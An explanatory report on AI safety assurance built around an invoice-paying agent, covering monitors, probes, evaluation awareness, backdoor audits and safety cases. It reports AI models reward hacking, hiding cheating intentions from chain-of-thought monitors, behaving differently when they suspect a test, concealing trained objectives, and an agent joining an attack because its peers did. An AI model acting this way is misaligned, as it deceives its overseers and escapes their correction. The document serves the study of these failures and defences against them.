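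Melo and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks always stop, because they perform a fixed number of calculations. If the input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice there are too many, since even a 1,000-character email takes up 8,000 bits, which allows more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. An agent runs its network many times, but it must also stop if its framework limits the number of steps, as PocketFlow's verified policy does.

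In practice, they suggest checking each output instead of the whole model. A function called a judge approves or rejects each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless one. The system then always satisfies the judge, whichever model it contains, provided the model always stops. The payment rule is a judge of this kind, with a refusal as the harmless output.

This only moves the difficulty to writing the judge. "Pay no more than the order allows" is easy to write as a program, but nobody can write one for "pay what the company would want to pay". The difficulty of stating the target seems a better reason for managed alignment than undecidability. Even if every verification problem were easy, the company would still need the loop, because it could verify only the parts of its target that it had managed to state.

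Großmann accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. But he argues that they are the right standard for anyone who promises alignment in general, since such a promise has to hold in rare cases too. That standard is fair for an agent that can act on the whole internet. The invoice company can get a proof for its payment rule and use the loop for everything the rule doesn't cover.

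### Setting misaligned agents against one another

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose a more unusual approach called managed misalignment. People would run many agents with different goals and let them restrain one another without a central controller, instead of trying to align one system. In the supplement, they argue that if the agents' goals are unrelated, the probability that all of them become harmful falls exponentially with their number.

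If each of ten agents had an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, all ten would do so only once in ten billion cases. But the chance that at least one becomes harmful would be 65%, and one is enough to do harm if it can reach the bank. Independence is also doubtful, because different language models often make the same mistakes. The argument from undecidability also counts against the proposal, because if nobody can guarantee how one agent will behave, the same is true of the nine others meant to restrain it. An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), states that steering an AI is "equally impossible for exactly the same reason".

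To test the idea, the researchers had chatbots debate ten ethical questions, such as whether to restrict free speech to fight misinformation, and how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". They gave some chatbots roles, such as putting human welfare first or pursuing only efficiency. The chatbots took turns, and each kept the last ten comments in memory. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes, or three repetitive turns in a row. The experiment produced 1,029 comments.

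One set of debates used mainly proprietary models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A human expert in AI ethics joined these debates and tried to change the models' positions, for instance by questioning the value of human life. The other set used open models, which anyone can download. Two of these acted as provocateurs. Mistral-OpenOrca produced aggressive arguments against putting humans first, and TinyLlama generated extreme proposals, such as having AI govern people to protect the environment.

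The researchers scored each comment with an opinion stability index:

OSI = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone.

Each term is meant to be high when the comment resembles earlier ones. They counted a change of opinion when an agent's score dropped below a threshold for that topic. They attributed the change to a provocateur if that provocateur had recently said something similar, or if the agent's shifts followed the provocateur's.

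| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | One human | Two AI models |
| Changes of opinion | Few | Many |
| Clusters of similar comments, at the peak | 5 | More than 12 |
| Most easily influenced | LLaMA | openchat |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open models' variety makes them more resilient, because they are less likely to converge on one harmful view. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already misaligned.

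### What debates among chatbots can show

The difference between the open and proprietary models may come from the provocateurs, since the open models faced two AIs and the proprietary models faced one person. The 2025 version acknowledges that this probably caused some of the open models' greater variability. The grouping is also imprecise, because it counts LLaMA as proprietary although Meta publishes its weights.

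It is also unclear how well the index measures opinions. An agent can lower its score by repeating the same view in a longer or angrier comment. The complexity term splits the text into blocks of four bits, and only 16 such blocks exist, so the term mostly reflects length for anything longer than a sentence. The threshold is the topic's median score minus half the distance between the upper and lower quartiles, kept between 0.3 and 0.7. If the scores are spread evenly around the median, this is the lower quartile, so about a quarter of the comments would fall below the threshold even in a very steady debate, unless the limits moved it. The researchers checked a sample of the results themselves but report no check by independent raters.

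Even a perfect index would not have measured safety, because the reported results are all about comments, and none of them show an agent stopping another from doing damage. The researchers also did not try to persuade a commercial model to give up a harmful view, so the claim that commercial models are harder to correct is a guess. They did observe that provocateurs arguing for extreme positions could sway the open models. For a company, that is at least as much a weakness as a strength, because a fraudster could do the same.

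Debates could still answer the narrower question of how the monitor responds when it flags a payment and the agent argues for it. The company could run 500 such debates about invoices whose correct treatment it already knows, and count how often the monitor withdraws correct flags and how often it withdraws mistaken ones.

Managed misalignment also resembles a sensible accounting practice, in which one person orders goods and another pays for them. A company could have one model look for reasons to pay an invoice and another look for reasons not to. But it would want a fixed rule, such as sending disagreements to a clerk, instead of relying on the two models to balance each other.

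### Bumpers for a badly aimed ball

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, applies the correction loop to model training. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train the model and audit it in many ways at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind training to a point before the problem, change something and try again. Monitoring after release can catch problems the audits missed.

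The essay's central bet is that the process will reach a model without warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Bowman thinks half a dozen good and largely independent detection methods would be enough for models at about the level of human experts. The tradeoff is that the plan mostly gives up on confident arguments from principle that a model is safe. The essay gives Claude 3.7 as a small early example. Tests on partly trained versions found signs that it was cheating on programming tasks, and changes to its training partly fixed this.

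Repeated attempts have a cost, as Bowman admits, because they select for models that get past the audits. Suppose a share m of attempts produce a misaligned model, and the audits catch a share d of those and pass every good model. The probability that a model is misaligned even though it passed is

m(1 − d) / (m(1 − d) + 1 − m).

If audits catch 95% of misaligned models and half of all attempts produce one, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned, and developers need about two attempts on average to get a pass. If nine in ten attempts produce a misaligned model, 31% of the models that pass are misaligned, and a pass takes about seven attempts. A model that passes on the seventh attempt therefore deserves less trust than one that passes on the first, even though both faced the same audits.

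Two of the essay's arguments look weaker than they did in 2025. It argued that an evasive model would have to tell real opportunities from artificial tests, and do so with little more unwritten reasoning than the models of that time could manage. Models have since become better at recognising tests and at reasoning without writing it down. Bowman expected the plan to fail eventually for systems much better than people at reasoning, but hoped that earlier models would by then be doing much of the safety research.

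If the invoice company rents its model, it can use only part of this plan. It can't rewind the training, but it can return to an earlier version, change the software around the model and report the fault to the vendor.

### Making bad behaviour expensive

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares correcting a model's outputs one by one to keeping order in a city that has police but no property rights. Chai instead proposes building a model from competing modules, each with a function such as reasoning, knowledge or rules. Modules would gain or lose computing resources according to their performance. If one module invented a fact, it would conflict with the knowledge module and lose resources, so honesty would become the best way for a module to keep its resources. People would choose the modules, set the initial strength of their interactions, and watch for warning signs,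 such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources.

The paper is entirely conceptual and reports no experiment showing that honesty would be the modules' best strategy. Today's large language models also don't come divided into modules like these. But the idea works at the level of a company. Suppose the invoice agent loses points for wrong payments and none for sending an invoice to a clerk. It would lose the fewest points by sending everything to the clerks. This resembles a failure Chai warns about, in which all the modules converge on bland and useless output. If a referral costs the company £5 of a clerk's time and a wrong payment costs £500 on average, the agent should refer an invoice when the chance of an error is above 1%. Scoring the agent with those two costs would encourage this, as long as the company finds the wrong payments.

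Chai and Bowman both aim for systems that people can correct, not for perfect ones, but they disagree about opacity. Chai's claim that an opaque system "cannot be corrected because its failures cannot be diagnosed" is too strong. The company can see that early payments follow urgent emails, and can make the payment software wait for the due date, without knowing what happens inside the model. But a diagnosis from outside may be wrong about the cause. If the agent is responding to flattery, and urgent emails happen to contain more of it, telling the agent to ignore urgency will not help.

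### Evidence on whether correction works

Correction by training has clearly had some success. Chai, who thinks it works at the wrong level, still credits training on human feedback with turning erratic text generators into systems that are helpful, honest and harmless in most interactions. Bowman argued in 2025 that developers had not yet failed badly at alignment, since widely used models had shown no deep departures from what their makers intended. That claim is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face. Großmann quotes one of the agents involved, which wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its peers were taking part and it should continue.

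A correction is much more useful if it carries over to situations that nobody trained for, but training is least reliable there. Großmann cites work by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. If the company retrained its agent on a hundred urgent emails paired with the right response, the agent might learn only to disregard the word "urgent", and still pay early when a supplier writes "as soon as you can".

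More correction can also make behaviour worse. Training usually optimises a proxy, a score that imperfectly measures what people want. In experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), optimising the proxy harder at first improved performance on the standard it represented, then worsened it. If the company scored its agent only on how few invoices it paid early, training might first stop the early payments and then, if continued, teach the agent to pay late.

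Corrections may not last. Dev and colleagues (2026), another of Großmann's sources, found that people can remove the safety training from open models fairly easily. The researchers removed it on purpose, but a company that retrains its agent for a new task could perhaps undo an earlier correction by accident. This is one more reason to keep old incidents among the permanent tests.

Deciding whether to release a model matters as much as correcting it, but a company can easily neglect this decision when it has already spent heavily on the model. Bowman admits that many warning signs will be ambiguous, because no sharp line separates a model's errors from deliberate bad behaviour. He calls for a response whenever well-informed experts see a non-negligible chance of severe misalignment, but he also lets the depth of the investigation depend on the risks that competitors are taking. This makes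 wishful thinking easy, though a company can reduce it by deciding what counts as a pass before it sees the test results.

### Removing the signal and leaving the fault

Training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score. If the score comes from a detector, a model can raise it by losing the fault or by making the fault harder to detect, and the detector can't distinguish the two. Suppose a monitor reads the invoice agent's chain of thought and flags 50 comments a month such as "the supplier sounds upset, so I'll pay now". The company retrains the agent to avoid these flags, and they fall to five a month. If early payments also fall, from 160 a month to about 16, the correction worked. If they fall only to 150, the agent has mostly stopped writing down its reason, and the company has lost a useful warning.

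Something very similar happened in a 2025 OpenAI experiment that Großmann cites. Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model hid its intentions and went on cheating. Großmann also cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately trained models to deceive and found that the deceptive behaviour could survive standard safety training. Descriptions of tests may also affect how models behave. After Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts that describe evaluation procedures, the models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

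The danger also undermines the calculation about repeated audits, which assumed that audits would keep catching 95% of misaligned models. If retraining cut that rate to 50%, and nine in ten attempts still produced a misaligned model, 82% of the models that passed would be misaligned.

One reply is to keep some detectors out of training. The company can do this on a small scale by collecting 1,000 difficult invoices, using 800 to correct the agent and holding back 200 to test it. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% on the 800 but only to 9% on the 200, the agent has learned little beyond those 800 invoices.

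Keeping a detector out of training doesn't protect it completely, because developers who retrain whenever a model fails a hidden audit still select for models that pass it. But this pressure is much weaker than that of training directly against the detector, since each attempt yields only one result, while direct training may use thousands of scores to adjust the weights. It also helps if developers look for the cause of a failed audit. If a badly designed reward taught the model to cheat, they can repair the reward without training the model to satisfy the audit.

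When a hidden test reveals a serious fault, the company has to use the case to correct the agent, even though the test will no longer be secret. It also has to add the case to the ordinary tests and find a new hidden one. Random audits make new hidden tests easier to find because each month brings payments that haven't been used in training. The clerks should check those payments against bank statements and counted deliveries, which the agent can't change by choosing its words more carefully.

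## What still has to be known about the inside of the model

The company could make nearly every correction described so far without looking inside the model. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this situation in a 1956 textbook on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In his example, an engineer is given a sealed box and may change its inputs and record its outputs, but may not open it.

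Ashby thought that this was often enough. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates the principle that a rich enough record of inputs and outputs can replace knowledge of a system's structure, provided that the tests can tell its possible responses apart. The paper applies this to agents that use software they cannot inspect, but a company is in the same position with its agent. The proviso is important because if an agent misbehaves only when an email contains a certain phrase, its record looks perfect until someone tries the phrase.

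Ashby also stated a law of requisite variety. The variety V of a system is the logarithm of the number of states it can be in. If an environment E produces disturbances and a regulator R responds to them, the variety left in the outcome E′ satisfies

V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R).

Ashby's law of requisite variety can limit how well a simple guard controls a complicated model. If 12 kinds of error can reach an accounts department that has only three possible responses, at least four different outcomes remain, since 12 ÷ 3 = 4. But this limit applies only when the same response to two different errors leads to two different outcomes. It doesn't apply to refusing a payment, which keeps the money in the bank whether the agent asked for a penny too much or for the entire balance. The law matters more when the company wants the right payments to go out, because its controls then have to distinguish one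 invoice from another.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that is much weaker than its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If the title were literally true, the proposal would fail, because the company has no model of how its agent works.

Let s be the state of the system, r the regulator's response and z the outcome, which depends on both. A regulator is "good" if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

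H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, which lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Let z₁ be at least as common overall as z₂.
2. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to z₁ in that state, the outcomes would be more predictable and the entropy would fall. So the regulator was not optimal.
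3. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only when the outcome is the same either way. The simplest optimal regulator doesn't vary it at all, so its response is a function of the state, r = h(s).

The "model" in the title is just the function h. The standard criticism is that few people would call this a model, since a lookup table qualifies, and so does a regulator that always does the same thing, if that is optimal. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator must contain anything it could use to predict the system. It also equates good regulation with steady outcomes, even when the steady outcome is bad, such as paying every invoice twice.

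Still, the formula r = h(s) is a useful guide to what the company has to know. The regulator can ignore any difference between states that doesn't change the right response. If two agents with entirely different weights make the same requests in the same circumstances, the same controls will suit both, so a model of the agent's behaviour is enough. But the regulator has to distinguish states that need different responses. One agent may pass a test because it is reliable, and another because it recognised the test. If their outputs are identical, no rule based on outputs can treat them differently, but a rule based on measurements taken inside the model might.

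Such a measurement gives engineers the one internal quantity that a particular safeguard needs, and it can reveal a problem without explaining the cause. It is much less than a full mechanistic explanation, which would break a network into parts and describe how they interact to produce its behaviour.

### Probes that screen every prompt

As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from these numbers. The simplest kind gives each number a weight, adds up the results and averages them over the prompt:

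score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and n is the number of tokens. Developers choose the weights w using labelled examples, then flag any prompt that scores above a threshold. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe costs very little to run.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect people asking Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, and in their tests the probe that averaged its scores across all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes a short harmful request. If the request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and its tokens score 10 each while the rest score −1, the average is still almost −1.

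Their solution was to score short windows of ten tokens and take the highest score. This can cause the opposite error, because a longer prompt has more places where harmless text might score highly by chance. One design, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, but the design they selected for further experiments did much better. They compared it with language models that read only the text of the prompt, a black-box baseline for the same task.

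| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short coding prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Flags a very long ordinary prompt | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Misses a short attack | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% | 55.4% |
| Misses an attack spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% | 27.4% |
| Misses an attack that uses a known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
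| Misses an attack disguised in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% | 41.8% |
| Weighted average error | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The weighted average looks much better than most of the rows above it because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure the probe is slightly worse than Flash, but it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, though the uncertainty is large.

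Probes are the most mature of these instruments, and work by Kramár and colleagues informed the ones Google now runs in Gemini. An invoice agent's vendor could use a probe to screen all 100,000 invoices for signs of manipulation and pass perhaps 8,000 a year to a slower monitor. Fraudsters who adapt to the probe would remain a problem, since Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attackers.

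It is also easier to probe for harmful requests than for an agent's own bad intentions, because experts can read a prompt and label it as an attack more confidently than anyone can label an intention.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes clean test results hard to trust, and a model can know it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looks for this awareness in six open models with a simple probe. The probe comes from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it.

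At the best layer, every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 is well above chance but poor for an alarm. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 1% of real prompts will catch only about 6% of tests. The real prompts were ordinary conversations and the test prompts came from benchmarks, so the probe may be detecting exam-like wording rather than anything resembling a suspicion that the model is being tested.

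The probe's scores had almost no relation to what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it was aware of being evaluated. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was about the same as for a random direction. But adding the test-like direction to the activations made the models mention evaluation more often, so the direction has some causal effect.

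Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more ambitious instrument, developed at Anthropic. Its output is text instead of a score. One copy of the language model receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of them. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both for a close match, measured as

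1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average over many texts. Zero is no better than guessing the average, and one is perfect. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could have invented a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the plain meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

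The descriptions are harder to check when they concern evaluation awareness, because nobody can observe what a model suspects. The researchers instead compared tests with real use, pushed the activations toward more or less suspicion, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, all of which should change how much awareness they measured. The measured awareness generally moved as expected. It exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested.

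Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 5% because the instrument flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, or 4%, and both were about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation score slightly above 5% means little. In one test the instrument also detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. They recommend using the instrument to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

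Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test is a black-box alternative that takes far fewer resources. This might work too, but there are two objections: the question prompts the model to look for clues it had not used before, and a deceptive model could lie.

### Switching the suspicion off

Once developers have found such a direction, they can subtract it from the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. Partly suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised the rate of misalignment to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

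Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI's o3 in which removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Such experiments require permission to change the reasoning text, which ordinary customers don't have.

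Neither figure is the rate to expect in real use. Subtracting a direction may change more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and Heidari and colleagues found that strong changes of this kind can make a model produce empty responses. But if a test result changes a lot when developers suppress that suspicion, the original result was weak evidence, which is useful to a vendor deciding whether to release a new version of the invoice agent, even without an exact rate.

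### Hidden objectives and hidden causes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such tools help an auditor by using a model with a known secret. Its makers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score another model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

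An AI agent then investigated the model with different sets of tools, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in its scoring. Agents with the activation descriptions could discover this just by talking to the model, without seeing any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this. Sparse autoencoders, an older method that splits activations into thousands of features, did not reliably help.

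However, the black-box baseline was strong when the auditor had the right documents. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also did not significantly help agents find more of the individual quirks. The researchers had adjusted their grading to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured their tool, although they checked the grades against their own judgements. They also planted this objective through documents that name it, and an objective that arose by accident in training might not have a label.

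Tracing a known fault to its cause may be a more practical use. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

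They confirmed the cause by inspecting the data, a sensible precaution because the descriptions often contain false claims. Some mention quotations or names that do not appear in the text the model read. Claims about general themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable.

The invoice agent's early payments are a similar problem. Outside observation might not show whether the agent responds to urgency or to the flattery that often accompanies it. If descriptions of its activations kept mentioning praise, the vendor could send it flattering emails with no urgency and urgent emails with no flattery. The descriptions would help the vendor choose what to test, but the test would need only inputs and outputs. Describing the activations behind every payment would also be too expensive, since each description comes from a full-sized copy of the model.

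### Comparing two versions from the inside

Internal measurements may also be useful in change control. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in open models before and after retraining that deliberately planted faults, such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Well-chosen neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually less accurate than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

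Their most worrying result concerns models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the correction would seem to have worked if someone tested only the model's answers.

Instruments also need to be checked again after the model changes. Heidari and colleagues followed two models through training and found that the direction for evaluation awareness turned by about 44 degrees in one and 34 in the other between the base model and the first stage of further training. It moved by less than four degrees in later stages. A vendor could probably keep using a probe built after the first stage, but should not assume that one built on the base model still works.

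These comparisons work only if the two versions share an ancestor. If the vendor trains a new model from scratch, neuron 500 in the old model has no particular connection to neuron 500 in the new one. The company's nightly run of 1,000 old invoices works for any replacement and needs no access to the weights, so it remains the better general check for unannounced changes. But it can't reveal a change that affects none of those invoices.

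### Whether safety depends on interpretability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 that it is unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how powerful, autonomous AI systems work. A common argument for this view is that a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs people want to see, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. On this view, only interpretability can make high-stakes use safe.

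Nanda used to accept that argument but now objects that its proponents hold black-box methods to a strict standard while assuming that interpretability would meet it. Networks store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, and the best tools for separating them still make errors, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Without a breakthrough, Nanda expects neither approach to give highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. But interpretability can still add a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods.

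Such a signal can be valuable even if it is fairly poor. In the earlier example, one monitor let five wrong payments through each year. Adding a second language model that missed half of those five would reduce the number to 2.5. Adding a probe that caught only 60% of wrong payments would reduce it to two, provided the probe's misses were unrelated to the first monitor's.

Whether a probe's errors would be that independent depends on the kind of fault. If the agent registers that an invoice is suspicious and pays it anyway, its activations may contain a sign of the suspicion that its text does not. If the fraud fools the agent completely, there may be nothing for a probe to find. Internal instruments therefore seem better suited to catching concealment than honest mistakes, and most of the invoice agent's wrong payments are probably mistakes of that kind.

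Others doubt that a full explanation of a model is possible. Even if they are right, instruments such as probes would still work, because a probe only needs to read one property of the model.

The charge of recklessness is harder to answer in general, since no current model would pass a requirement of full understanding. It is a reasonable argument against giving an agent open-ended power over something irreplaceable. But that requirement seems too strict for an agent that can lose at most £400,000 before the next top-up, whatever is happening inside it.

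Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain models fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly tried to understand the full mechanisms of networks. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

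This supports the view that safety engineers should not wait for a complete explanation, though it doesn't show that one is impossible. Lindsey's reasons also count against doing without internal measurements. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring the chain of thought looked easier than interpretability when Nanda set out the case against relying on interpretability, but that advantage has been shrinking.

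### What outside auditors can see

Most of these instruments need access that only the developer has. A company that rents its model can't read the activations, and professional auditors often can't either. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors with access to the weights can search for failures far more effectively.

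Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outside auditors need more than a model's text output because a model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. An auditor who could read only the text would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo Research wants auditors to receive at least the raw chain of thought, the activations, permission to retrain the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also argues that auditors should be able to suppress evaluation awareness if the developer can do so in its own tests. They could work in isolated environments to protect trade secrets.

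Apollo Research is an auditor and would benefit from these rules, but its argument is sound when the question is what a model might be concealing. It also claims that training can suppress outputs more easily than activations, but this may stop being true if developers start training models against the instruments, as OpenAI did when it penalised signs of cheating in a model's reasoning.

Access in practice has been much narrower. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same. Reviewers in this position can check whether an argument follows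 from the evidence in the report, but not whether the evidence is right or complete.

This may improve. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The invoice company could not run such an audit itself, but it could ask its vendor for the results and for a statement of what the auditors were allowed to examine.

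### What each safeguard needs

Several of the safeguards for the invoice agent require no knowledge of the model's internals, and the others require specific measurements rather than a full mechanistic explanation.

| Safeguard | Internal knowledge it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rule and supplier register | None | The rule holds whatever the agent requests |
| Payment holds, rate limits and a capped bank account | None | They limit losses from any cause |
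| Checks against counted deliveries and bank statements | None | The evidence comes from outside the model |
| Monitor that reads the chain of thought | Evidence that the text still reflects how the agent decides | The agent may decide without writing down its reasons |
| Cheap screening of every email | Activations, and labelled examples to train a probe | A text classifier needs no access but costs far more to run |
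| Testing before release | Signs of evaluation awareness, and the effect of suppressing it | A good result may only mean that the model recognised the test |
| Change control | None for repeated tests; both sets of weights for an internal comparison | Repeated tests miss changes that affect none of their inputs |
| Correcting a fault | Often none; sometimes clues to the cause | Several causes can produce the same behaviour |
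| Audit for hidden objectives | Activations, and training data if possible | A model may conceal an objective in everything it writes |

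## Combining the parts into a safety case

A company could have every safeguard described so far and still not know whether its agent is safe enough to use. Engineers in older industries answer that question with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965.

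A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "the agent will make at most ten wrong payments next year". An argument divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. The evidence may be a proof, a test result or a record of past operation. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. If they write it at the end to justify a decision already made, they risk producing what the field calls "paper safety".

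### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter kind of safety case in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It allows only five kinds of argument step, each with conditions attached, because free-form arguments leave too much room for mistakes. Wherever possible the reasoning should be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are.

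Evidence rarely implies a claim by itself, so a step can have a side-claim that explains why the evidence is enough. For example, a test with planted errors can show how many real errors the monitor will catch, but only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Once the company has written down this assumption as a side-claim, a reviewer can object that staff planted only the kinds of error they already knew about.

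The company can show that such an objection is mistaken, change the system so that it matters less, or accept it as a residual doubt. If a doubt is significant and the company can't remove or reduce it, the case has failed, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much doubt is acceptable, so decision-makers have to choose one.

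Some engineers measure confidence in an assurance case by counting the doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, which is 7|10 if the engineers have resolved seven doubts out of ten. A team could improve this to 17|20 by inventing ten easy doubts and resolving them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour, and recommends recording the reason for including or dismissing each doubt.

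### Why a robber might not steal a diamond

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four types and illustrates them with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | Could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
| Control | Is in jail | Could not cause one under the restrictions in place |
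| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Could cause one, but reliably behaves well |
| Deference | Cannot get the diamond, according to the head of security | Is safe, according to a credible AI adviser |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. Inability arguments are probably already failing for the strongest models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that these arguments will likely no longer be viable, given the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in the attack on Hugging Face. A trustworthiness argument has to rule out bad behavior on rare inputs that no tester tried and in conditions that differ from those in the tests. Before developers can defer to an AI adviser, they need a trustworthiness argument for that adviser.

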